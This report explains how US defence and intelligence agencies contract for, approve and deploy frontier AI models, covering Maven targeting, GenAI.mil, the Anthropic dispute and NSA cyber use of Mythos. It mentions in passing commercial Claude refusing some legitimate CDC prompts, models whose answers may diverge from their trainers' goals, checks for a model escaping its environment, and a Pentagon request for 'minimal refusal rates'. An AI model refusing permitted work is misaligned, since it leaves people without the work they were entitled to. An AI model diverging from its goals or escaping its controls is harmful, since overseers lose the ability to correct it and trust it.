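# How governments buy frontier AI models for national security, and how ready buyers and sellers are

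## What governments buy when they buy a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Nearly all of those that armies and spy agencies use are large language models, which companies train on enormous collections of text and other data to answer questions, write code, summarise documents and carry out tasks on a computer. American defence and intelligence agencies began using one, Anthropic's Claude, in 2024. By September 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) offered three rival models to about three million staff, and its commanders chose targets using software that included commercial models.

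A handful of companies make frontier models, mainly for customers other than governments. Governments have long experience buying weapons and software, but their usual ways of buying either don't suit a frontier model.

### Weights, services and agents

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, the model's weights, until its answers are good enough. Anyone who holds the finished weights and has enough computing power can run the model. Most customers never receive the weights. They buy a hosted service, in which the customer sends a request (a prompt) over a network to a model running in a data centre and receives a reply. The company running the service can swap the model, block a request or close an account.

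Classified networks cannot depend on a company's own servers, so the company has to hand over the model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, the company supplies Claude to the department or one of its main contractors and then cannot read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. A monitor on the government version scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The government's copy does not change on its own, and nobody can patch it like ordinary software. To change it, the company trains a new model and the government replaces the old one.

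Companies can also adapt a model to a customer by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, wants to license commercial models, leave their development to the vendors and customise them with the department's own data. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic dedicates to national security users. The choice of version can affect which prompts a model will answer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

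An agent is a model with tools attached. With access to files, a browser or a programming environment, it can work through a task in many steps without asking for direction at each one. The buyer then has to worry about what the model does as well as what it writes.

### Neither an aircraft nor ordinary software

The F-35 fighter and the Columbia-class submarine will serve until late in this century. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that construction of the first Columbia began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Defence planners could live with such timescales, the paper argues, because they could roughly foresee the pace of science and technology, but with AI they no longer can.

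Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that the leading model changes every month, maybe every week (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on ChatGPT Mil, the Pentagon's edition of OpenAI's chatbot, began in February 2026, but the chatbot did not go live until the end of August (Nextgov, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). A government's copy of a model stays the same unless it is updated, so a buyer who does nothing falls behind a market that changes every few weeks.

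A language model also differs from ordinary software in that nobody wrote its rules. When ordinary software fails, an engineer can in principle find the faulty line. The district court took it as undisputed that language models can give responses that diverge from their trainers' goals or reflect mistaken judgements in the training data, and that the danger grows when a model acts as an agent with little supervision. Evaluators therefore test by sampling, giving the model prompts that mimic real work and comparing its answers with baselines and human responses. A good result is evidence about the prompts they tried. This limit applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

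A frontier model also has a wide range of uses. The buyer of a transport aircraft can specify how much cargo it must carry and how far. But the same language model may draft a travel claim in one office and sort intelligence reports in another, and doing the first job well is little evidence that it can do the second. Using one model so widely concentrates risk, since losing it can stop work in many places at once.

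### Sellers, intermediaries and buyers

Four American suppliers matter most: Anthropic with Claude, OpenAI with ChatGPT, Google with Gemini, and xAI with Grok, which now reaches the Pentagon under the SpaceX and Starshield names. The Pentagon signed agreements with all four in 2025, worth a combined $800 million according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

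Other firms usually stand between the model's maker and the person using it. For example, when an analyst typed a question into the Maven Smart System, the military software for combining intelligence and choosing targets, in early 2026, the answer came from Anthropic's model, Claude. Palantir, the data-integration company that built Maven, sent the question to Claude through its own AI platform. Amazon Web Services hosted Maven, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licences. Anthropic's usage policy, a contractual list of forbidden uses, applied through the platform partners that had agreed to it, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

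Stanley's office is the central buyer for the American military. It also runs GenAI.mil, the shared platform for commercial models on unclassified work. The General Services Administration buys for the rest of the federal government, and in August 2025 it announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches. The deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks, has spoken of wanting access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Some allies already use Maven, and British agencies have access to at least one American frontier model through the UK's AI Security Institute.

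### Office work

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Gemini alone. ChatGPT Mil and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's grade for its most sensitive unclassified data. Staff use the platform for travel forms, planning papers, and policy and logistics documents. Pentagon officials have boasted of using it to produce reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

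The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* says GenAI.mil passed one million users in its first two months, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a top official's figure for September. User counts are weak evidence of how much work gets done. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home matched four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil would not let the official build agents. Stanley had told Congress in May that the platform had deployed more than 60,000 agents. Both accounts may be right if access differs between offices, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat adoption as a measure of productivity.

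### Intelligence and targeting

Project Maven began in 2017 to have computers analyse drone footage, because the Pentagon had far more video than its analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The broader Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed afterwards, combines satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and reports on friendly forces on one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which are narrower than frontier models and recognise objects in images, mark possible targets with a yellow box. A user picks a target, compares the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches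 the result on the same screen.

Language models arrived late in this history. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Inside Maven, a language model lets users ask questions in plain English, searches their documents, looks for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections and helps develop possible courses of action. One anonymous official, quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, estimated that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. In a better-known comparison, *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in 2022 did targeting work that had required 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. That result predates Claude's arrival by two years, so it is evidence for the value of Maven but hardly for that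 of frontier models.

The war with Iran, which the United States began on 28 February 2026 as Operation Epic Fury, was the system's largest test. In his Written Statement for the Record (2026) to a House subcommittee, Stanley credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets, and said Maven had more than 50,000 users. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had said in March that his forces used "advanced AI tools" and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. He did not name any system, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, and Stanley's statement does not mention Claude.

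The public account of Claude's role in the strikes rests on unnamed sources. The Washington Post, in a story carried by OODA Loop, cited three people familiar with the system who said that Maven, with Claude inside it, helped find and rank 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder, citing the same newspaper, adds that the system suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates. In September, Michael said that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier, which establishes that Claude had been in Maven. It is not publicly known what Claude did there during the strikes, or how much of the speed came from older computer vision and plain data handling.

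In the worst known error of the Iran war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that it is unclear what role, if any, AI played, though in his account of Central Command's preliminary assessment the school was on an AI-generated target list. Officials blamed old maps that still showed the building as part of a military base. RUSI's analysts agree that the fault looks human, but think AI tools were almost certainly involved somewhere in preparing the strike. Both can be true because software that speeds up targeting also speeds up strikes based on wrong maps.

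### Cyber operations

Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, on 7 April 2026 and limited access to about 40 organisations. The NSA was one of them, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk the month before. The NSA first ran Mythos on its own systems and then used it to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*.

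In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was moving to use Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations. According to Ferreira's account of that report, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026), about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. It is unclear whether Mythos has been used in a live operation. Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, states as fact that the NSA uses it to conduct cyberattacks, which goes further than the reporting.

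The firmest public evidence concerns defence. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had described a controlled test in which a later version, Mythos 5, got into almost all of the agency's cyber systems within several hours. Chomsky reports Warner's account, which is on the record but second-hand, in *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*. Later that month, parts of the NSA lost the model because the White House had restricted access to it, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

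### Dated outline, 2024 to 2026

- 2024: US defence and intelligence agencies begin using Claude.
- November 2024: Palantir and Anthropic announce that Claude will run on classified networks.
- March 2025: The Pentagon starts using Claude Gov.
- July 2025: The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.
- December 2025: GenAI.mil opens with Gemini.
- 9 January 2026: Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" term into the Pentagon's AI contracts.
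- 27 February 2026: President Trump tells all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refuses to drop two limits on use.
- 28 February 2026: The war with Iran begins.
- 3 March 2026: Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- 9 March 2026: The Pentagon decides to make Maven a program of record, with its own line in the budget.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos.
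- 5 June 2026: A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, sets US policy on AI in national security.
- June 2026: Parts of the NSA lose access to Mythos 5.
- 27 August 2026: A federal district court rules the actions against Anthropic unlawful.
- 31 August 2026: ChatGPT Mil and Grok join GenAI.mil.
- 10 September 2026: Michael puts the Pentagon's move off Claude at about 90% complete, with the rest due by the end of the month.

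### Four questions about readiness

An institution is ready if it can reliably do what its role in national security requires, including when something fails. For the buyer of a frontier model, readiness depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Can the buyer judge the product? It has to test a model whose maker cannot fully predict it, for jobs the maker may never have seen, before a better model makes the results stale.
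2. Can it control the product's use? Maven alone has more than 50,000 users, several companies stand between them and the model's maker, and on classified networks the maker cannot see what they ask.
3. Can it keep working if the model is withdrawn? American agencies faced this twice in the first half of 2026, with Claude and then with Mythos 5, and both times their own government gave the order.
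4. Can it learn of failures in time? A wrong answer from a language model often reads just like a right one, and a supplier that cannot see the prompts will hear of a mistake only if the customer notices it and passes it on.

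## How the contracts are written

An American defence or intelligence agency can order a frontier model from a government catalogue, get it as part of another company's software, or sign an agreement with the company that makes it. The choice affects how much the agency can negotiate, and how much Congress, auditors and the public can find out afterwards.

### Ordering from the catalogue

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of goods and services whose prices and basic terms it has already negotiated with suppliers. Any federal agency, including the Pentagon, can order from it, though ordinary purchasing rules still apply.

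GSA has offered AI models for almost nothing under a programme called OneGov. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that an agency could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, the business edition of OpenAI's chatbot, for $1. A deal for Claude followed within a week, and in September GSA added Grok at $0.42 per organisation.

These were introductory offers. According to Carahsoft's *OpenAI Federal Government Purchase Guide*, a reseller's leaflet, every agency's ChatGPT deal ended on 30 September 2026, whenever it began. GSA then arranged a 27-month successor, due to start the next day, with half-price usage, no minimum order and no commitment to spend. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) adds that the company will waive a licence fee that is normally $15 per user per month. Suppliers meter usage in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so an office that uses ChatGPT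 more will now pay more. GSA calls the new deal the next logical step because agencies increasingly use AI in their regular operations.

GSA credits OneGov's AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings and with widening access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. It doesn't explain what the agencies would otherwise have paid. At $15 a month, licences for 3.5 million people would cost $630 million a year, so assuming that every employee would otherwise have had a full-price licence could easily produce savings on this scale, even though many would presumably have had no licence.

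### Buying the model inside another product

When an agency buys software like Maven, it signs with the software company, which has its own deal with the model's maker. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (*The New York Times*, 2026) attributes the Pentagon's wide use of Claude to one such arrangement, Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. It treats Anthropic's own $200 million agreement as a separate pilot for analysing imagery and other intelligence.

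Many Pentagon users got their first models this way. When the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced its agreements with the model makers, it said it was already supplying models to military commands through an Army workspace built by the company Ask Sage, and to others through Maven and the data platform Advana (CDAO, 2025). Cloud companies resell models too. Amazon Web Services agreed in March 2026 to sell OpenAI's products to government customers for classified and unclassified work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Teams With AWS to Strengthen Government Partnerships*, which cites two unnamed sources who spoke to The Information.

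Under this route, all the purchasing rules still apply to the main contract, but they bind the software company and reach the model's maker only through its private agreement with that company. An outsider who obtains the main contract may learn little about the model. The government also doesn't have to decide separately to keep the model. The Pentagon gave Maven its own budget line in March 2026, and the maker of whichever language model Maven contains can receive some of that money without winning a separate competition.

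### Other transaction agreements

The Pentagon's direct deals with the model makers are other transaction agreements, a contract form that Congress first allowed in 1989 for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. These agreements are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, including the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies the standard clauses for government contracts. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, writes in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) that the two sides start with a "blank sheet of paper". They can negotiate over who owns the resulting software, for example, and the supplier doesn't have to set up a special accounting system for the Pentagon.

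Most of these agreements are for prototypes, but a prototype does not have to be a new invention. The governing statute, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, defines prototype projects to include "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", so a chatbot already on sale to the public can qualify.

The Pentagon must also meet one of four conditions. Usually, a "nontraditional defense contractor" takes a significant part in the project. The label has little to do with size, and GAO lists Microsoft, one of the biggest recipients, as nontraditional. The other three conditions are that all the main participants are small or nontraditional firms, that outside money covers at least a third of the cost, or that a senior official finds exceptional circumstances.

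How far up the Pentagon the decision must go depends on the expected cost:

- Between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must state in writing that the agreement meets one of the four conditions and that this form of contract is essential to the project's success.
- Above $500 million, the decision goes to a more senior procurement official, and the congressional defence committees must get 30 days' notice.

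Each of the four agreements with model makers had a ceiling of $200 million, so the statute did not require advance notice to Congress. A single $800 million agreement would have required it. There is no evidence that the Pentagon split the work to avoid notifying Congress, and hiring four rival companies is an obvious reason to have four agreements.

Some ordinary safeguards still apply, including procurement ethics rules and a requirement that officials use competition "to the maximum extent practicable". If an agreement provides for more than $5 million in payments, GAO can normally inspect the supplier's records. But that right does not cover a company that gave no other government body audit access in the previous year, and the contracting office can waive it after telling Congress why.

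The form's greatest attraction for a supplier may be that the Pentagon can award a production contract without another competition, provided it chose the company competitively for the prototype and decides that the prototype has succeeded. The production contract can be another flexible agreement or a standard one. If it will cost more than $100 million, a senior official must find it essential to critical national security objectives and notify the defence committees, though the notice is required only at the time of the decision.

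In March 2025 Hegseth made other transaction agreements and a related simplified procedure the default for much of the Pentagon's software buying. GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found no real increase in their use by December. But the agreements were already common. GAO counted more than $18 billion in commitments in fiscal year 2024, up from $1.8 billion in 2016.

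### Ceilings and commitments

OpenAI received its agreement in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI received theirs on 14 July. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC, but not xAI. CDAO named xAI as a recipient the same day, so by elimination the AIQ Phase award must be xAI's.

A contract ceiling is the most the government can pay. The sums it had committed were about a hundredth of the ceilings. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes procurement records, has a page for each agreement under its number: *HQ08832590012* for OpenAI, *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic, *HQ08832590013* for Google and *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase.

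| Supplier | Ceiling | Committed | Date of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200 million | $1,999,999 | March 2026 |
| Anthropic | $200 million | $1,999,998 | August 2025 |
| Google | $200 million | $1,999,998 | August 2025 |
| xAI (as AIQ Phase) | $200 million | $1,999,998 | August 2025 |

The recorded sums total just under $8 million, against combined ceilings of $800 million. Three of the records are old and may omit money added by later amendments. OpenAI's is more recent. By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had extended that agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised the recorded sum by one dollar.

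Spending normally falls short of a contract's ceiling. GAO found that by April 2025 the Army had committed about $1.4 billion of a $21.9 billion ceiling for Microsoft's augmented-reality headsets, after technical trouble and cuts to the programme. But headlines about "$200 million contracts" gave the public a poor idea of how much money had changed hands.

They also drew attention away from a deal with more money committed. In October 2025 U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyber warfare arm, signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training" and committed the full $3.5 million, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. The journalist Jack Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, attributes its obscurity partly to the rules for publishing such deals. USASpending, the government's main public spending site, leaves out other transaction agreements.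 Another federal database includes them, but its website now requires a login.

### What the companies agreed to do

When the Pentagon announced the awards, it did not specify the missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Much more about the work became public in September 2026, after The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted.

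The stated aim was to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces (The Intercept, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). The prototypes were for uses including "warfighting", automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. All four agreements also refer to refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

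Much of the text concerns people and information. The companies agreed to:

- brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading;
- comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI;
- send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis;
- forecast the risks of models they expect to release soon.

Google was also to run seminars on responsible AI and brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use the technology. In return, the companies could receive test data for military tasks and briefings on operations, threats and future plans. This access will give them an advantage over companies without it when they bid for the next contract.

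The risk forecasts drew the sharpest criticism. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products. She wants independent assessment instead. The Pentagon reasoned that the companies know the most about what is coming next. That is surely true of unreleased models and is a reason to listen to the forecasts, but the Pentagon would still need someone without a product to sell to check them.

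Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, described engineers working in lockstep with the military on "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The passages that The Intercept quotes show close collaboration on intelligence and autonomous systems, but they do not mention targeting or killing. They also describe promised work, and there is no public record of how many of the briefings and exercises took place.

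### Later amendments and the black ink

As the work went on, officials added items to the list of what the companies must deliver. They redacted the descriptions of these items before releasing the agreements, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Anthropic's talks over an amendment to its own agreement broke down in February 2026 because the company would not give up two limits on use.

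OpenAI reached a deal that month for work on classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". In an amendment dated 27 February, the company agreed to place engineers with the military to help government staff install and use its system. The engineers can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region. This ties the company to the military much more closely than a software licence would.

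The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The Intercept found no such section in the documents for Google or xAI. This is weak evidence that the contracts differ, because the government had not yet released those companies' equivalent agreements for classified networks.

OpenAI claims in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that its deal has more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It also says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Outsiders cannot check the claim about safeguards against the contract while the relevant pages are redacted.

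In May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts except that they allowed any lawful operational use. She asked for the full text, any differences between the companies' terms, and the reasons for choosing Reflection.

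### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Companies train their models to decline some requests, such as those for help with weapons. A military user may have good reasons to ask for such help, and a model that keeps refusing is of little use to them. But refusals are one of the few safeguards that can keep working on a classified network, which the supplier cannot access.

One of the released documents, an updated version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003, contains a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Whether OpenAI accepted this request is disputed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) presents evidence that it did. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the pages it received is labeled a draft. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI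 agreed to a version of P00003 that day. The Justice Department lawyer handling the case also told the reporter that the clause was in the final agreement.

Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporter to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. OpenAI says the page came from an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not include it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft.

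OpenAI's account could be right. The February signature shows agreement to something called P00003, but not necessarily to the text that The Intercept received. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. But both sides' explanation confirms that the Pentagon asked for the clause. If the explanation is right, the department released the wrong version of a contract in a lawsuit about that contract, and its lawyer at first vouched for that version. Publishing the signed page would settle the matter.

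### What $200 million is worth in a negotiation

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a November securities filing. Its Pentagon agreement could pay at most $200 million over two years:

- $200 million ÷ 8 quarters = $25 million a quarter
- $25 million ÷ $17 billion ≈ 0.15% of quarterly revenue

If only the roughly $2 million on record as committed is counted, the share falls to about 0.0015%. Anthropic's growth made the agreement less significant to the company within a year of signing. Its revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so the same $25 million would have been about 1.8% of that quarter's revenue.

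The sum is also trivial for the Pentagon, since $100 million a year is about 0.01% of its budget of nearly $1 trillion. Neither side could put much pressure on the other by threatening to end this one agreement.

The calculation leaves out Anthropic's sales through Palantir and other partners, any production contract that might have followed, and the effect of a public quarrel on other customers. All of these could be worth far more than the prototype. Rival suppliers gave the Pentagon more leverage over Anthropic than money did. Warren's letter cites a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections to the "any lawful use" term.

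### Do flexible contracts earn their keep?

Supporters of flexible agreements say that the standard rules drive commercial companies away. GAO has found that the cost of special accounting, disputes over intellectual property and the time it takes to win a contract deter firms outside the defence industry. Officials at the Space Development Agency, which buys military satellites, told GAO that flexible agreements brought in companies that would not otherwise have worked with them. Space Force officials said that one such agreement cut two to three months from a selection process they had expected to take five. That saving matters for AI models, which may be out of date by the next quarter. *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, recommends that Congress widen the authority to use these agreements so that the Pentagon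 can buy more like a commercial customer.

It is less clear that frontier AI companies needed the flexibility to sell to the government at all. Within two months of signing with the Pentagon, OpenAI was also selling ChatGPT through GSA's catalogue, under ordinary rules. A reseller handled the orders, which presumably spared OpenAI much of the paperwork. Licences for an office chatbot are easier to fit into a standard contract than the work of engineers posted to a combat headquarters, so the case for writing a contract from scratch is stronger for the engineers' work.

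The drawbacks of flexible prototype agreements show up later. Of 18 weapons projects GAO examined, ten had moved or planned to move from these agreements to standard contracts, which officials said gave them a better view of suppliers' costs and a lower risk of overpaying. The Pentagon also cannot tell how often its prototypes lead to lasting purchases. It reported that 48 standard production contracts had grown out of prototype agreements in fiscal year 2023, but GAO found that only seven of the 48 were standard production contracts.

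Competition can suffer too. HigherGov's records list the four AI agreements as competed, a status that helps allow production contracts without a new competition. A company left out in 2025 could then be unable to compete for the larger purchase. The eight agreements of May 2026 reduce this risk, and the Pentagon said they would keep it from becoming locked in to one supplier. But adding suppliers does not show how the Pentagon chose them. When DefenseScoop asked in 2025 whether anyone had vetted the first four companies' models before the awards, an official replied by describing what the contracts were for.

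The Brennan Center is a legal think tank critical of the Pentagon's approach. Its *Business of Military AI* argues that oversight must continue from a system's purchase through its use. Flexible contracts do not prevent this. The government cited military and commercial secrecy for its redactions, and it could do the same with a standard contract. The statute on prototypes does not stop the Pentagon from showing its contract terms to the defence committees. Congress could also lower the $500 million threshold for advance notice without limiting officials' freedom to negotiate terms.

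## Security approval and delivery to government networks

After a contract is signed, security officials must approve the company, the cloud service that runs the model, and the model's use on a particular network before government staff can use it there. Anthropic's lawsuit made public much of the company's record on these steps. The best evidence on timing comes from OpenAI, whose chatbot reached the Pentagon's shared platform more than 14 months after the company's first award.

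### Clearing the company

A company needs a facility clearance before its staff can do classified work. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, which cannot apply on its own. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon's vetting body, then examines who owns and controls the company, looks for foreign influence and vets the senior managers. Employees who will handle classified information also need personal clearances.

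Anthropic got a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. At the time, the company barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon did not treat those limits as a security risk.

The clearance is a judgement about a company's people and ownership, so it is little evidence of its model's quality. It is a much bigger obstacle for newcomers than for established suppliers, which do not repeat the full process for every model. A start-up that begins 18 months of vetting today will have to compete with the models available when the vetting ends.

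### Approving the cloud service

For unclassified work, the government approves the cloud service its staff use to reach the model. FedRAMP, a programme run by GSA, does this for the whole federal government. An assessor checks the service against a list of security controls covering, for example, who can log in, how the service encrypts data and how fast the provider fixes flaws. The list is longer for services where a breach could do more damage, and FedRAMP High is the most demanding level. Other agencies can reuse the results, and the provider must keep reporting on its security.

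The Pentagon adds its own scale of impact levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's network, sets the requirements for each:

- Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, such as personnel files and export-controlled technical data.
- Level 5 covers more sensitive information of that kind, along with unclassified national security systems.
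- Level 6 covers secret information.
- Level 7 is a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

In June 2025, GSA and the Pentagon approved Claude for FedRAMP High and for Defense Department Impact Levels 4 and 5. The court record does not give a starting date, so it is unclear how long approval took.

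These approvals concern the security of the service. An assessor can confirm that prompts stay inside the approved cloud, but finding out whether the model's answers are good requires separate tests of its behaviour.

### How government versions differ

Anthropic protects the public version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it, and requires users to agree to a usage policy. The safeguards are weaker in Claude Gov, the government version, because its monitor cannot block a prompt. The usage policy is also looser, and by January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's platforms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

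OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) focuses on where ChatGPT Mil runs and what happens to its data. OpenAI says the system runs in an approved government cloud and that the company does not use the Pentagon's data to train its public or commercial models. That promise does not rule out OpenAI employees seeing prompts. The company also mentions safeguards in the model and the surrounding platform but does not explain what they block.

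OpenAI may keep more control on classified networks than Anthropic had. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman told employees in February that the government was willing to let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", a layered system of protections. But there is no public account of what that system can monitor or block on a classified network.

The government versions also have their own sets of features. ChatGPT Mil launched with chat, file handling, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users set up for a particular task. The Department of War said more features would follow. Grok for Government, from SpaceX's Starshield business, lets users choose between fast and more thorough reasoning and save "playbooks" for recurring tasks.

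### Installing a model and updating it

Preparing a model for the Pentagon's platform is "arduous", a former defence official who took part in such tests told Nextgov. Staff must find enough computing power, track users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask. While DISA builds this environment, the NSA looks for ways an attacker could break into it or the model could escape from it.

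Anthropic has no access to Claude on a classified network after handing it over. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it for operational use. Anthropic responds to their questions and requests but does not run or supervise the tests.

These tests start again whenever the government wants a newer model. The court record does not include how long a round takes. The public can often use a new model on the day it is released, so classified users get it later even if the round is quick. In return, the government gets good protection against tampering, because a supplier with no access to the model cannot secretly alter it, but the supplier also cannot quickly repair a fault.

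### GenAI.mil from one model to three

On 9 December 2025, Pentagon staff found a pop-up on their computers reading "I want YOU to use AI". Some wondered whether their computers had been hacked, according to a senior Army official in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, and the Pentagon's own news service also acknowledged the suspicion. Posters and an email from Hegseth soon confirmed that the platform, GenAI.mil, was real. He told every member of the department to log in, learn it and start using it immediately.

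The first model on the platform was Gemini for Government, approved for level 5. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reports that users needed a common access card, the department's standard identity card, and a connection to its unclassified network. A green banner reminded them what they could and could not share.

The military had other chatbots before GenAI.mil. The Air Force was already closing its own, NIPRGPT, and one defence official said people were "furious" that the replacement could do less. A senior Army official disagreed, rating Gemini among the best models the military had supplied. By early February, every branch except the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, had made GenAI.mil its main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Army also kept some of its older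 tools.

At launch, the site's menu listed Grok, ChatGPT and Claude as coming soon. The Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* promised Grok for early 2026. OpenAI announced its own agreement on 9 February, and in June an OpenAI official expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July. Grok and ChatGPT both appeared on 31 August.

Claude never became available on GenAI.mil. It had held level 5 approval since June 2025, six months before the platform opened, so a lack of security approval is unlikely to be the reason. When the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude for the platform in autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on use, and Anthropic refused to drop two of them.

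Even with three models, GenAI.mil is for office work. Pentagon and OpenAI officials said in background talks that they did not want to use OpenAI's models for combat. OpenAI added that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power to suit combat.

### How many people use it

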